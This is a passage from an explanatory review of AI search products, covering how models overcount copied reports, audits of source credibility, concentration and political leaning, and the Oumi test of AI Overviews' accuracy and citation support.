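Telling the models to consider credibility and disregard simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the ranking. The researchers therefore retrained one of the smallest models, Gemma-3-4B. They recorded its answers to prompts without repetition and trained a copy to give the same answers whether or not a table appeared twice. Retraining combined with a prompt about credibility reduced the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 in contests between government and social media. In contests between government and no source, the effect fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for government.

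These models were small or older, from families released in 2024 and early 2025, and they picked from set options without reasoning first. An AI search product writes prose and can report that its sources disagree. But the set options may not fully explain the models' choices. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most of the models seldom chose it, even though nothing in the tables could settle the question.

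### Repetition in newer models

Results for newer models are more mixed. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed four models news reports in which invented outlets made false claims about invented people, then asked whether each claim was true. The table gives the percentage of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three different wordings | Three copies and a note that they share one source |
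|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6 | 71 | 34 | 74 |
| phi4 (14B) | 21 | 90 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 100 | 0 |

The two small open models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, behaved much like the models that Schuster and colleagues tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report, so copies could barely raise its acceptance rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76% with copies, which could be chance, but the model accepted every claim that three outlets reported in different words. With that model, a press release that several sites reword could carry more weight than one that they reprint exactly.

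When the note about a shared source was included, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance fell to zero for three copies of a report, compared with 64% for a single report, even though three copies should count for no less than one. The model also rejected true claims that came with the note. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the claim, when the note only gave the number of sources.

A model can also identify the better source without choosing accordingly. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models two conflicting sources, one with a record of seven correct reports out of eight and the other with four, then swapped the records. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 could all identify the better source at least 98% of the time. The swap reversed GPT-6 Sol's choice every time, but it moved Opus 4.7's choices by only 33 points and GPT-5.4's by 6. GPT-5.4's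 choices moved by 75 points depending on whether two agreeing reports came from one original record or two.

*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in medicine, where several publications often report the same trial. In each of three test cases, GPT-5.5 identified the publication with independent evidence in all ten attempts. But when it had to weigh the evidence, it gave a second report of the same trial too much credit in all five attempts. In later cases, an instruction to group publications by study cut the error from four attempts in five to none.

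Some current models can weigh copied reports almost perfectly if the prompt states in numbers how strongly reports from the same source depend on each other. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested models on problems with two sources and three reports from each, in which any one report had a 65% chance of being right. With the dependence stated in numbers, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the correct probability, but the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5, with its reasoning mode off, gave three exact copies the weight of 2.9 independent reports. When the prompt described the dependence in words instead, Opus 5.5 matched the exact answer on 319 of 998 problems and GPT-6.1 Sol on 435, down from all 998 for both. However, they no longer had the numbers needed to calculate that answer.

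All of these experiments gave models prepared texts, so they don't show what a live search product does with copies. The closest evidence comes from Zhen and colleagues, who checked which brands in the cited pages also appeared in the answers of four Chinese products. Brands found in only one cited page appeared in the answer 2.1% of the time, compared with 59.9% for brands found in 11 or more. Products that counted each copy as a separate recommendation would produce this pattern, but so would products that sensibly favoured brands with many independent recommendations.

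### Nine copies against one trial

Suppose a manufacturer announces in a press release that its new weedkiller is harmless to bees. The system retrieves copies of the release from nine gardening sites and one university report of a trial in which the product killed bees.

If the nine pages are copies, counting them as nine independent sources greatly overstates the evidence that the product is harmless. If each page has a 65% chance of being right and the pages err independently, every page supporting a claim multiplies its odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. The university's page cancels one of the nine, and the other eight raise even odds to about 140 to 1 that the product is harmless. If the nine are copies, they count as only one page, and the odds stay even. Even if the university's trial has a 90% chance of being right, counting the copies as nine sources gives the manufacturer's claim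 a probability of 97%, compared with 17% when they are counted as one.

Many real cases fall between exact copying and full independence, because one of the nine writers may have phoned a bee expert before publishing. Shao and colleagues cite a standard formula for this, which assumes that the sources' errors follow a normal distribution with equal spread and that each pair of errors has correlation ρ:

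effective number of sources = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Nine pages count as one source if they are exact copies (ρ = 1), as 1.8 sources if ρ = 0.5, and as nine if they are unconnected (ρ = 0). Counting each origin only once is therefore wrong when later reports add information. In one set of problems, three reports shared a source label but erred independently, and the researchers told the models to count only the first report from each source. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction, and the root-mean-square error of their probabilities rose from near zero to about 21 percentage points.

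A search product would also have to identify for itself which pages are copies. Metales and colleagues used software that compares wording to look for copies in 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019, and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. In a sample of 123 pairs with a real connection, 52 were news agency stories, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, and only 8 were press releases. The software missed all 600 rewrites by three language models. A second method, which checks whether a report adds new names and figures, caught 81% to 91% of those rewrites but only 17% of real articles that drew on a shared source, because journalists usually add their own details.

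Removing copied reports helps when software can identify them. In a simulated news stream, showing a model only one report from each group of copies cut its acceptance of copied false claims by 10 to 24 points and of true claims by no more than 4.2 points on average. Relying on publishers to declare their sources would be less safe. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a stated origin changed how much weight models gave to evidence, even when nothing in the text authenticated that origin.

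Equal coverage is a poor guide to fairness here. If the press release and the trial report share no statements, an answer that contains only the manufacturer's claims gives nine pages a coverage of 1 and the trial a coverage of 0, which makes EC 0.18. AI Overviews averaged 0.177, so an answer that left out the only independent evidence would score close to average. An answer drawn half from the release and half from the trial gives all ten pages a coverage of 0.5 and gets a perfect EC of 0.

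That even split seems reasonable for the weedkiller, but it would score just as well in a case where it was wrong. If nine separate trials had found no harm to bees and the tenth page were an anonymous forum post, an answer that gave half its space to the post would again have an EC of 0, and readers would think the question was open.

A fair answer about the weedkiller could use one sentence for the manufacturer's claim that the product is harmless to bees and another for a university trial's finding that it killed them. If the answer names the source of each claim, a reader can see that nine links to gardening sites add no evidence to the manufacturer's claim. The answer should also include any limits of the trial, such as a small number of hives, because a single study can be wrong.

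### What happens to "perhaps"

A careful trial report would include such limits, and a press release probably would not. *Answer Bubbles* provides some evidence on cautious wording in AI answers. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the words in GPT-4o-mini's answers without search. The share was 1.5% when the model searched (40% lower) and 1.0% in AI Overviews (60% lower). The researchers concluded that search removes signs of doubt while preserving signs of confidence.

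The numbers support a weaker conclusion. Only the 40% fall compares the same model with and without search. AI Overviews run on a Google model that may hedge less even without search. GPT-4o-mini's answers also grew from 87 words to 140 when it searched, so they contained about two tentative words on average in both cases. Words of certainty such as "always" and "never" became rarer too, falling from 1.0% to 0.7% with search and 0.5% in AI Overviews. Tentative words fell by a larger proportion, so the ratio of certain to tentative language rose from 0.39 to 0.49 in both search systems.

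A bigger problem is that the study compared the answers with those of a model that could not search. The word "perhaps" is less warranted when a model has just looked up a date than when it answers without searching. To show that answers remove hedges found in their sources, researchers would have to compare each sentence with the passage it came from.

Counting tentative words is also a crude way to measure uncertainty. It misses the doubt in "One small trial found that the product killed bees" and counts the "perhaps" in "perhaps you would prefer a wildflower meadow", which expresses no doubt about a fact. The results also varied by subject. On technology, AI Overviews used 64% fewer tentative words than GPT-4o-mini with search, but on history, education and business the two hardly differed.

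In both search systems the study examined, pages with words of certainty or of cause and effect, such as "definitely" and "because", had higher coverage than the pages cited alongside them. Long pages are more likely to contain such words, so the length effect may partly explain this. If assertive wording itself raises coverage, the manufacturer's press release would get more coverage than the cautious report of the trial, even if the system retrieved only one copy of each.

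## Bias in source selection depends on the standard of comparison

Source-selection bias is a systematic difference between the sources a product cites and a stated standard of comparison. For any property that researchers can count or score, such as the share of citations that go to shops, it can be written as

bias = average over the cited sources − value given by the standard

The difference is systematic if it persists over many queries and is larger than chance would produce. Bias in this sense is not always a fault. If a product cites universities more often than a conventional results page does, it is biased towards universities, and most users would welcome that.

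### Ten citations and four verdicts

Researchers can judge the sources in an AI answer against the conventional search results for the same query, an outside credibility score, a balance of political or expert opinion, or the sources that other AI products cite. The same list of sources can be biased by one of these standards and unbiased by another.

Suppose a user asks whether to spray a weedy lawn, and an AI search product cites ten pages. Four come from universities, three from gardening magazines, two from shops that sell herbicide, and one from a forum. Eight of the ten recommend spraying. A rating service gives universities a credibility score of 0.9, magazines 0.7, and shops and forums 0.4.

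| Standard | What the standard gives | The ten citations | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional results page | 2 in 10 from universities, 8 in 10 for spraying | 4 in 10 and 8 in 10 | Bias towards universities, none on spraying |
| Credibility score | No source below 0.6 | 3 in 10 below 0.6 | Bias towards unreliable sites |
| Survey of lawn scientists | 5 in 10 for spraying | 8 in 10 | Bias towards spraying |
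| Rival AI product | 7 in 10 from universities | 4 in 10 | Bias away from universities |

The citations are the same in every row. The conventional page favours spraying as heavily as they do, so comparing the two shows no bias on spraying, the one point where both differ from expert opinion. An AI search product can inherit a skew from its underlying search engine, and this comparison cannot detect it.

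A credibility score becomes a standard only when someone decides what level sources should reach, such as the 0.6 in the table. Most of the large audits don't set a level. They compare the average score of the AI product's sources with that of the conventional results, which makes the conventional results the standard. The outcome then depends on who rated the sources and which conventional links the researchers counted.

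### Whether AI Overviews cite less credible sites

Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews linked to fewer high-credibility sites and more low-credibility ones than conventional results did. They collected 2.8 million results by running their queries as if from 243 countries. In a sample that large, even a very small difference can be statistically significant. They took their credibility ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news and media websites on failed fact checks (40% of the grade), sourcing (25%), transparency (25%) and one-sidedness (10%). It sorts sites into three credibility tiers, and the researchers merged the middle and bottom tiers.

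Xu and colleagues found the opposite using a continuous score from 0 to 1 that combines several expert and crowd ratings. Reuters scores 1, the New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The sites cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the other links on the same results pages, and the cited sites averaged higher in all 19 topic categories.

The choice of rating organisation does not explain the disagreement. When Xu and his co-authors repeated the comparison with Media Bias/Fact Check's factuality ratings, AI Overviews still led by 0.106. The merged tiers might explain some of the disagreement, because they put sites with mixed records in the same group as sites that promote conspiracy theories.

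A better explanation may be that the teams counted different things as conventional results. The pages that Xu's team collected had about 32 links each, and half of the links went to social platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, compared with 14.2% of the citations in AI Overviews. This table shows that the AI Overviews' lead in average credibility score depends on how far down the page the comparison goes.

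| Conventional links counted | Conventional results | AI Overviews | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First link only | 0.777 | 0.740 | −0.037 |
| First three | 0.753 | 0.736 | −0.017 |
| First five | 0.740 | 0.734 | −0.006 |
| First ten | 0.696 | 0.730 | +0.034 |
| Whole first page | 0.618 | 0.728 | +0.110 |

(The AI Overviews column varies because each row leaves out queries that had no rated link on one side.)

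The conventional lists in the Aral audit were probably much shorter than 32 links. Aral's team collected its results through SerpApi, a commercial service. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used the same service in December 2025 and got an average of 8.75 conventional sources per query. On a list of that length, most of the lead that Xu's team found would disappear, though, judging by the table, a little would remain.

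Grossman's team also used the same rating organisation and division between tiers as the Aral study, so its results provide a small check on the Aral finding. The team asked Google what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up in the last election, was known for. Medium- or low-tier sources made up 11.4% of the sources in AI Overviews, 10.6% in the conventional results and 15.0% in answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. Together with the figures for the top links, this suggests that AI Overviews cite sites about as credible as the first few conventional results, perhaps slightly less so, and clearly more credible than the whole page of conventional results.

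Both audits are open to doubt because many sites were unrated. Aral's team had ratings for 18.7% of the domains in AI Overviews and 20.8% of those in conventional results. The continuous score covered more, with 60.4% of the links in AI Overviews and 48.6% of those in conventional results. Both ratings were designed for news sites, so both audits might leave out a university's page on mowing height.

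Which sites have ratings also affects the size of the gap. Xu's team tried two further rating lists and, for a fair comparison, recalculated its own score using only the sites on each list. The lead of AI Overviews over conventional links then shrank from 0.122 to 0.008 on one list and 0.005 on the other, as the conventional links' average rose from about 0.6 to about 0.8. These lists evidently leave out many low-scoring sites that are common on Google's results pages, most likely social platforms. The original lead may therefore reflect little more than AI Overviews linking to social media less often. A single score for all of Facebook is also a poor guide to whether a particular post is accurate.

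The two audits also used different queries and ran on different dates. Neither paper separates these influences, so it is unclear whether Google's choice of sources improved from one audit to the next. Scoring the older results with the newer method would help settle this.

#### Google, Bing and Wikipedia

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, compared six AI products with two conventional search engines in the summer of 2025. Most of their 55,936 queries were questions that Google suggested in response to trending searches. They also used the trending keywords themselves and 2,281 controversial questions from the question-and-answer site Quora. The table's credibility and political scores come from Media Bias/Fact Check. The Gini index measures how unevenly citations are spread, and the popularity rank measures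 how many visitors the cited sites get.

| Product | Credibility (−10 to 10) | Political leaning (−10 left, 10 right) | Gini index | Median popularity rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing (conventional) | 4.38 | −1.18 | 0.89 | 2,412 |
| Google AI Mode | 3.23 | −1.02 | 0.85 | 1,809 |
| Grok | 3.17 | −1.25 | 0.76 | 2,507 |
| Perplexity | 2.95 | −1.20 | 0.83 | 1,362 |
| Copilot | 2.79 | −0.97 | 0.86 | 3,912 |
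| Google (conventional) | 2.54 | −0.53 | 0.87 | 746 |
| ChatGPT | 2.48 | −0.63 | 0.85 | 713 |
| Gemini | 2.16 | −0.73 | 0.77 | 3,805 |

The paper concludes that AI products do not outperform conventional search on credibility, but the result depends on the search engine. Four of the six AI products had higher average scores than Google, and all six had lower average scores than Bing.

Bing's lead is weaker than it looks. Only 9% of its domains had a rating. Of those, 28% were bing.com itself, which has a good score, and another 9% were cambridge.org, which has an even better one. A rough calculation without those two sites puts Bing's average at about 3.0, below AI Mode and Grok.

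Wikipedia has a large effect on the other averages. Its Media Bias/Fact Check rating converts to −0.9 on this scale, just below the midpoint, and Wikipedia made up nearly a third of all rated citations. For Gemini, which came last, the share was 41%. Each Wikipedia citation lowers the average on this measure, even in an answer about the life cycle of a dandelion, where many readers would not think less of the answer for citing it. The same rating could have affected the Aral audit. If Wikipedia falls in the middle tier, as its score suggests, merging the tiers reclassified every link to it as a link to a "low credibility" source.

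All these ratings apply to whole websites, so they cannot show whether a particular page is accurate, whether a person or a language model wrote it, or whether the answer reports it faithfully. Xu's team found little connection between the quality of an overview's sources and how well those sources supported its claims.

### Popular sites and concentrated citations

One complaint about variety in AI search is that it sends people to popular sites and neglects little-visited ones. Another is that it gives most of its citations to a few sites. The two are easy to confuse, but only the first would be fair if a product spread its citations evenly over a thousand famous websites.

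Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews linked to the 1,000 most-visited sites more often than conventional results did, and to less-visited sites less often. They measured popularity with a list from Cisco that ranks domains by how often devices look up their addresses. However, they also report in their supplement that 23.3% of the domains in AI Overviews were missing from Cisco's top million, compared with 21.2% of those in conventional results, which is the opposite pattern. Both results can be correct, because the main comparison averages shares query by query, but the reversal suggests that the effect is small or sensitive to the counting method.

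Grossman and colleagues found a small difference in the opposite direction. In conventional search, 37.8% of sources were in the top 1,000 of Tranco, a popularity ranking designed for research, compared with 36.5% in AI Overviews and 27.9% in Gemini. The source listed first was in the top 1,000 for 52.7% of queries in conventional search and 40.0% in AI Overviews, a much wider gap.

Both teams studied AI Overviews, took some of their queries from the same Google collection, and gathered data within a few months of each other in late 2025. The two popularity lists or the pooling of 243 countries in one audit might explain the disagreement, but nobody has tested either explanation.

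The choice of search engine for comparison matters here too. By median rank, every AI product in the table of eight products except ChatGPT cited less popular sites than Google did, but only Copilot, Gemini and (barely) Grok cited less popular sites than Bing did.

Xu and colleagues measured concentration by counting how many links went to the most frequent hosts (website addresses such as en.wikipedia.org). The top five hosts received 20% of the citations in AI Overviews and 47% of the links on the conventional pages. The top 100 received 57.1% of the citations and 72.3% of the conventional links. YouTube received the most citations (5.5%), followed by Wikipedia (4.4%). Since half of the conventional links went to a few social platforms, a comparison limited to ordinary web results would probably find a smaller difference.

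The Gini index summarizes in one number how unevenly citations are spread across sites. It is 0 if every site receives equally many citations and approaches 1 if a few sites receive nearly all of them. All six AI products had a lower index than either search engine, but the differences for AI Mode, Copilot and Perplexity could easily be due to chance. Grok and Gemini had the two lowest values, and they cited nothing in 82% and 38% of their answers, respectively.

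Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that AI search concentrates on a few outlets. He collected 366,087 citations from conversations in which people compared search models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity in spring 2025, and studied the 9% that went to news outlets. Reuters received 22.8% of OpenAI's news citations and the Associated Press 12.2%. The top 20 outlets received 67.3% of OpenAI's news citations, 31.9% of Google's and 28.5% of Perplexity's.

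This is consistent with the finding that AI Overviews spread their citations more widely than conventional results, because Yang looked only at news and had no conventional results to compare. Which system looks more concentrated also depends on the measure. In his figures, Perplexity's top 20 outlets had a smaller share than Google's, but its Gini index was higher (0.77 against 0.69) because it cited 1,430 different news sites, many of them only once or twice.

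### Which way the sources lean

Yang measures political leaning with scores from earlier researchers, who matched more than 1.5 million Twitter users to US voter records and scored each site by whether Democrats or Republicans shared it more. By that measure, left-leaning outlets received 14.5% of OpenAI's news citations, 23.6% of Perplexity's and 26.3% of Google's. Right-leaning outlets received between 0.3% and 1.2%, and nearly all the rest went to outlets in the centre.

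Aral's team reported that AI Overviews cited fewer left-leaning sources than conventional search, and more from the centre and right. This is compatible with Yang's finding because the two studies used different standards of comparison. Yang compared left-leaning sources with right-leaning ones, while Aral's team compared AI Overviews with Google's ordinary results, which earlier audits had found to lean left. AI Overviews could be left of centre and still be closer to the centre than the links below them. Yang cites a similar result from an audit by Jaidka and Furniturewala, in which an AI search tool was slightly less left-leaning than Google News across more than 80,000 queries about 11 countries with elections that year.

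The scores from Zhang and colleagues are harder to reconcile with this. Google's AI Mode averaged −1.02 and conventional Google −0.53, so the AI product was further to the left, though only by about half a point on a 20-point scale. Its average was still closer to the centre than Bing's. The discrepancy might arise because AI Mode is a different product from AI Overviews, or because a few extreme sites can move an average even when the shares of left and right sites hardly change.

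Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the most left-leaning average, and only 16% of its answers had sources that averaged exactly zero. These results cover only the minority of Grok's answers that cited anything.

Site-level political labels can also be odd. The left-leaning outlets in Yang's data include Sina (a Chinese portal), RBC (a Russian business news site) and Know Your Meme (a site that explains internet jokes). American Democrats on Twitter may well have shared them more than Republicans did, but citing Sina in answer to a question about Chinese phones doesn't push the reader to the left. Many of the questions in the data were about technology, sport or entertainment. However, the leaning persisted after Yang adjusted for question type, topic and the user's country, so the mix of questions is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

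It is harder to decide what the balance should be. A product could cite left and right outlets in equal numbers, or it could match the left-right split among voters, among all news articles on the subject, or among outlets with a good record for accuracy. Equal numbers may conflict with accuracy. If outlets on one side had lower accuracy scores on average, a product that selected strictly by accuracy would cite the other side more. The products did well by Yang's credibility standard, which sets a fixed level. Between 89.7% and 96.2% of their news citations went to outlets with a score above 0.5.

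None of these audits compares citations with the balance of expert opinion. That would require researchers to read each page and record its position, because a single university's website can contain advice both for and against herbicide.

### How few sources the lists share

Two lists of sources can have the same average credibility and political leaning while containing entirely different pages. Grossman and colleagues used 11,500 queries to measure the overlap between sources from Google's conventional search, AI Overviews and Gemini, counting only queries for which all three returned sources. On average, 18% of the pages that appeared in either the AI Overview or the conventional results appeared in both. The figure was 16% for Gemini and conventional search, and 11% for Gemini and AI Overviews.

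Random variation explains little of this. When the researchers ran the same queries twice at the same time, with the same device type and location, the two AI Overviews shared 66% of their sources and the two conventional pages shared 78%. Gemini's answers varied more, sharing 46%, but this is still far more than Gemini shared with AI Overviews or the conventional pages.

Xu's team reported an apparently much larger overlap, with 70.2% of the domains cited in AI Overviews also appearing on the first page. But the team counted whole websites instead of single pages, compared them with 32 links instead of nine, and excluded conventional sites that AI Overviews did not cite. Only 31.5% of the domains appeared among the first five results. The citations from outside the first page were slightly more credible than the rest (0.757 against 0.724), and only 3.4% of them went to social platforms,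 so absence from the first page is not a sign of a poor source.

Grossman's team also found that AI Overviews cited google.com and YouTube more often than conventional search did. Google owns both sites, so this could be a sign that it favours its own properties. But other people make nearly all the videos on YouTube, and a good video on repairing a lawn may deserve to be cited. The comparison also used a short list of ordinary results, and the finding might have been different if it had included the blocks of videos that Google often shows on the same page.

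Government and educational sites were at a disadvantage in both AI Overviews and Gemini, even after the researchers controlled for popularity and type of website. The credibility averages would hardly reflect this, because the scores mostly cover news.

Gemini never cited 21 well-known publishers, including the New York Times, the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, although conventional search and AI Overviews each returned them for at least 20 queries. All 21 had blocked Google-Extended, a setting that lets websites keep their content out of Gemini's training and answers. Gemini's citations are therefore biased against these publishers compared with conventional search, but the publishers chose to opt out. Google says the setting does not affect AI Overviews, but AI Overviews were still less likely than conventional search to cite sites that used it, and the researchers could not explain why.

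### Other languages and other countries

Li and colleagues compared Google with Baidu, China's best-known search engine, by translating 500 English queries into Chinese. In Chinese, Baidu's most-cited host received 27.1% of all citations, compared with 6.6% for Google's. The Gini index was 0.895 for Baidu and 0.500 for Google. Baidu most often cited its own encyclopedia, publishing platform and question-and-answer service. The researchers counted these as separate hosts, so the company's total share was higher than 27.1%.

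Without Baidu's conventional results for the same queries, the audit cannot show whether the AI summaries introduced this preference or took it from those results. Readers also cannot compare its Gini values with those from other audits. Google's AI Overviews scored 0.462 in English in this audit, while Google's AI Mode scored 0.85 in the summer 2025 audit. Much of that difference probably comes from sample size, because most sites appear only once among 484 answers, while popular sites accumulate citations over tens of thousands.

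Changing either the language or the search company changed nearly all the sources. Google's Chinese and English answers shared 3.4% of their hosts, and Baidu's and Google's Chinese answers shared 3.2%. The answers were much closer in meaning. On a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, the median was 0.791 between Google's two languages and 0.813 between the two companies in Chinese. Different sources therefore don't necessarily lead to different answers. However, the measure doesn't assess accuracy, and it was calculated from only the opening of longer answers, so a caveat near the end would not have affected the score.

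The audit has limits that matter for any claim about China. The researchers searched from Milan, where Baidu may return different results than it does in China, and they used translated questions rather than ones Chinese users would type. They also pooled the hosts from all the queries, which makes low overlap likely when each list has hundreds of sites that appear only once.

The same product can draw on different sources on its website and in its phone app. Zhen and colleagues put 614 queries, three times each, to the websites and apps of four Chinese products (Doubao, DeepSeek, Yuanbao and Qwen). The website and app of the same product shared only about half of their source domains. Some of this difference would appear even if the same app were asked twice, but an audit of a website may still be a poor guide to what people see on their phones. Sources differed more between products than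 between the six industries the queries covered.

### Whether conventional search is a fair standard

Most of these comparisons use conventional search as the standard, which has its own biases. Earlier audits found that Google's news results leaned left and favoured a small number of outlets. Departing from that ranking could therefore be an improvement.

Conventional search engines also return different results from one another. Grossman and colleagues compared Google's and Bing's ordinary results for 100 queries, using a measure of overlap that gives more weight to top results. The overlap was 0.14, where 1 means identical lists. Google's ordinary results overlapped more with its own AI Overviews (0.23) and with Gemini (0.21) than with Bing. If difference from Google were evidence of bias, Bing would count as more biased than either AI product.

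Google's results matter as a standard of comparison because people are used to them, whether or not they are neutral. Bing has always differed from Google, but few people use it, so the difference had little effect on what the public read. AI Overviews, however, appear on the results page that most people already use. Someone who has learned that the first few links about lawn care usually include a university and a couple of shops has some idea how much to trust them. That experience is less useful with a list that shares only 18% of its pages with the old one. Website owners notice the change too, since a site that ranks well may not be cited in the AI Overview.

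This reply establishes that a change of sources matters to users, but not that the new sources are worse.

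## Correct, supported and well sourced are three different things

Researchers measure three properties separately because a good list of sources does not guarantee a good answer. An answer is correct if its claims are true. A claim is supported if the cited page contains what the answer attributes to it. An answer is well sourced if the pages it cites are generally reliable, which credibility scores try to measure.

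A claim can meet any two of these standards without meeting the third. Suppose an answer about the weedy lawn says that clover adds nitrogen to the soil, which is true. If the link beside that sentence leads to a university page on mowing height that never mentions clover, the source is good but doesn't support the claim. If the link leads to an anonymous forum post that says clover adds nitrogen, the claim is supported but poorly sourced.

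A false claim can also have a reputable source that supports it. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the BBC and coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), gives an example from a BBC test that year. Microsoft's Copilot answered a question about bird flu by saying that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, but its source was a BBC article from 2006. A user who opened the link would have found the claim there and might have missed the date.

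### The Oumi test

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to measure how often AI Overviews are right. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The Star's reprint of the Times article, *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that were not fully supported by their links rose from 37% to 56%.

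The questions came from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026) explains that each question had to have a single indisputable answer that would not change over time. Each also had to have caused an error in GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, two older OpenAI models. One question was when Bob Marley's home became a museum.

Webb (2026) describes the procedure in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. A program typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the overview, turned the image into text, and downloaded the linked passages. GPT-5 compared the overview's answer with the benchmark's. Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, then checked whether the linked passages supported each of the overview's claims.

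An overview counted as correct if it got the requested fact right, whatever else it said, but it counted as fully supported only if every claim in it was supported. For example, an overview that gave the right year for the Marley museum but the wrong street address would still count as correct.

Webb's account also differs from the newspaper's on what the 37% and 56% mean. Both are shares of all answers, including incorrect ones, to the 158 questions for which Oumi had usable overviews and links in both rounds.

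| Answers to the same 158 questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

Among correct answers, the share with an unsupported claim rose from 42% to 60%. With 158 questions, the drop in full support is probably too large to be due to chance, but the drop in errors could be due to chance. Results were similar for the larger set of 1,609 Gemini 3 answers that Oumi could assess. Of these, 91% were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported.

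These figures probably overstate how often the cited pages fail to support an answer, because HallOumi++ was given only the linked passages. A claim counted as unsupported even if the page confirmed it two paragraphs below the linked passage. Webb acknowledges that Google's model may have used other text from those pages, or pages it did not show. The figures better reflect what a user finds by reading only the linked passage.

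The individual errors had different causes. For the Marley museum, the overview gave 1987 instead of 1986. It cited a Facebook page that did not give the date, a travel blog that was inexact, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. Another overview contained the claim that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, even though it linked to the Hall's own website, which lists him among its members. A better source might have prevented the first error but not the second.

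### Google's objections to the test

Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, that the test used one AI to grade another, and that the questions don't reflect what people search for.

On the first point, Google prefers a version of the benchmark that it made by fact-checking about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. But that difference is large relative to the measured error rate of 9%. If 3% of the benchmark's answers were wrong, up to a third of the apparent errors could be mistakes in the benchmark.

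Oumi checked its judges by hand, but only on small samples. In 25 accurate overviews, HallOumi++ made no false positives and about 3% false negatives. A sample of that size can rule out a very unreliable judge but not a moderately unreliable one.

The third objection is the strongest. Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that it was "somewhat valid", though he also thought outside tests were necessary. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that choosing questions an AI model had already got wrong raises the error rate. Someone who asks for the capital of France should therefore expect an error rate below 9%. But a test of single facts misses some ways an answer can mislead. For example, an overview on how to fix a lawn could get every fact right but leave out the warning about pets.

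Google reports that in its own tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time when working without search. The company says AI Overviews are more accurate because they draw on search results. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Ortiz that Google has not published comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data for AI Overviews. Google has since moved from the model Oumi tested to Gemini 3.5, which it launched in May 2026.

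### Tens of millions of errors an hour

The newspaper combined Oumi's error rate with Google's more than 5 trillion searches a year and concluded that AI Overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The calculation is

5 trillion × 0.09 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 51 million an hour

The formula assumes that every search produces an AI Overview, which is false. Industry estimates for July 2026 put overviews on 43% to 48% of searches, which lowers the result to between 22 and 25 million an hour. Pew Research Center's browsing panel saw them on 18% of searches in March 2025, which lowers it to about 9 million. *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives a figure of up to 225 billion a year, or about 26 million an hour, which is what the formula yields if half of all searches show an overview.

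The calculation also assumes that overviews are wrong as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA questions. If the true error rate were 2% and overviews appeared on 43% of searches, there would still be about 5 million errors an hour. But nobody has measured the error rate on a representative sample of searches, so any hourly total is mostly a guess.

### Checking 98,020 claims against their sources

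Researchers were auditing citations before AI Overviews existed. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Liu, Zhang and Liang as the foundational audit of whether citations support the text they accompany. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 test by Columbia University's Tow Center in which ChatGPT's search feature confidently misattributed material in most cases. The products have since changed too much for either audit to describe current versions.

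Xu's team ran a much larger check on the AI Overviews it collected in March and April 2026. Its program downloaded the text of the cited pages, and Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, split each overview into single factual claims. An overview about the 2026 NFL draft became 13 claims, including that the draft would take place in Pittsburgh and that ABC would broadcast it. Grok then compared each claim with the full text of all the cited pages and gave it one of five verdicts. The table shows the results for 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews.

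| Verdict | What it means | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page says so directly | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
| Vague | A cited page supports the claim in less specific terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m., which a page said only of the 2025 ceremony |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | Coachella tickets were on sale at AXS, when the pages named only other sellers |
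| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon, when a page said it would loop around without entering orbit |
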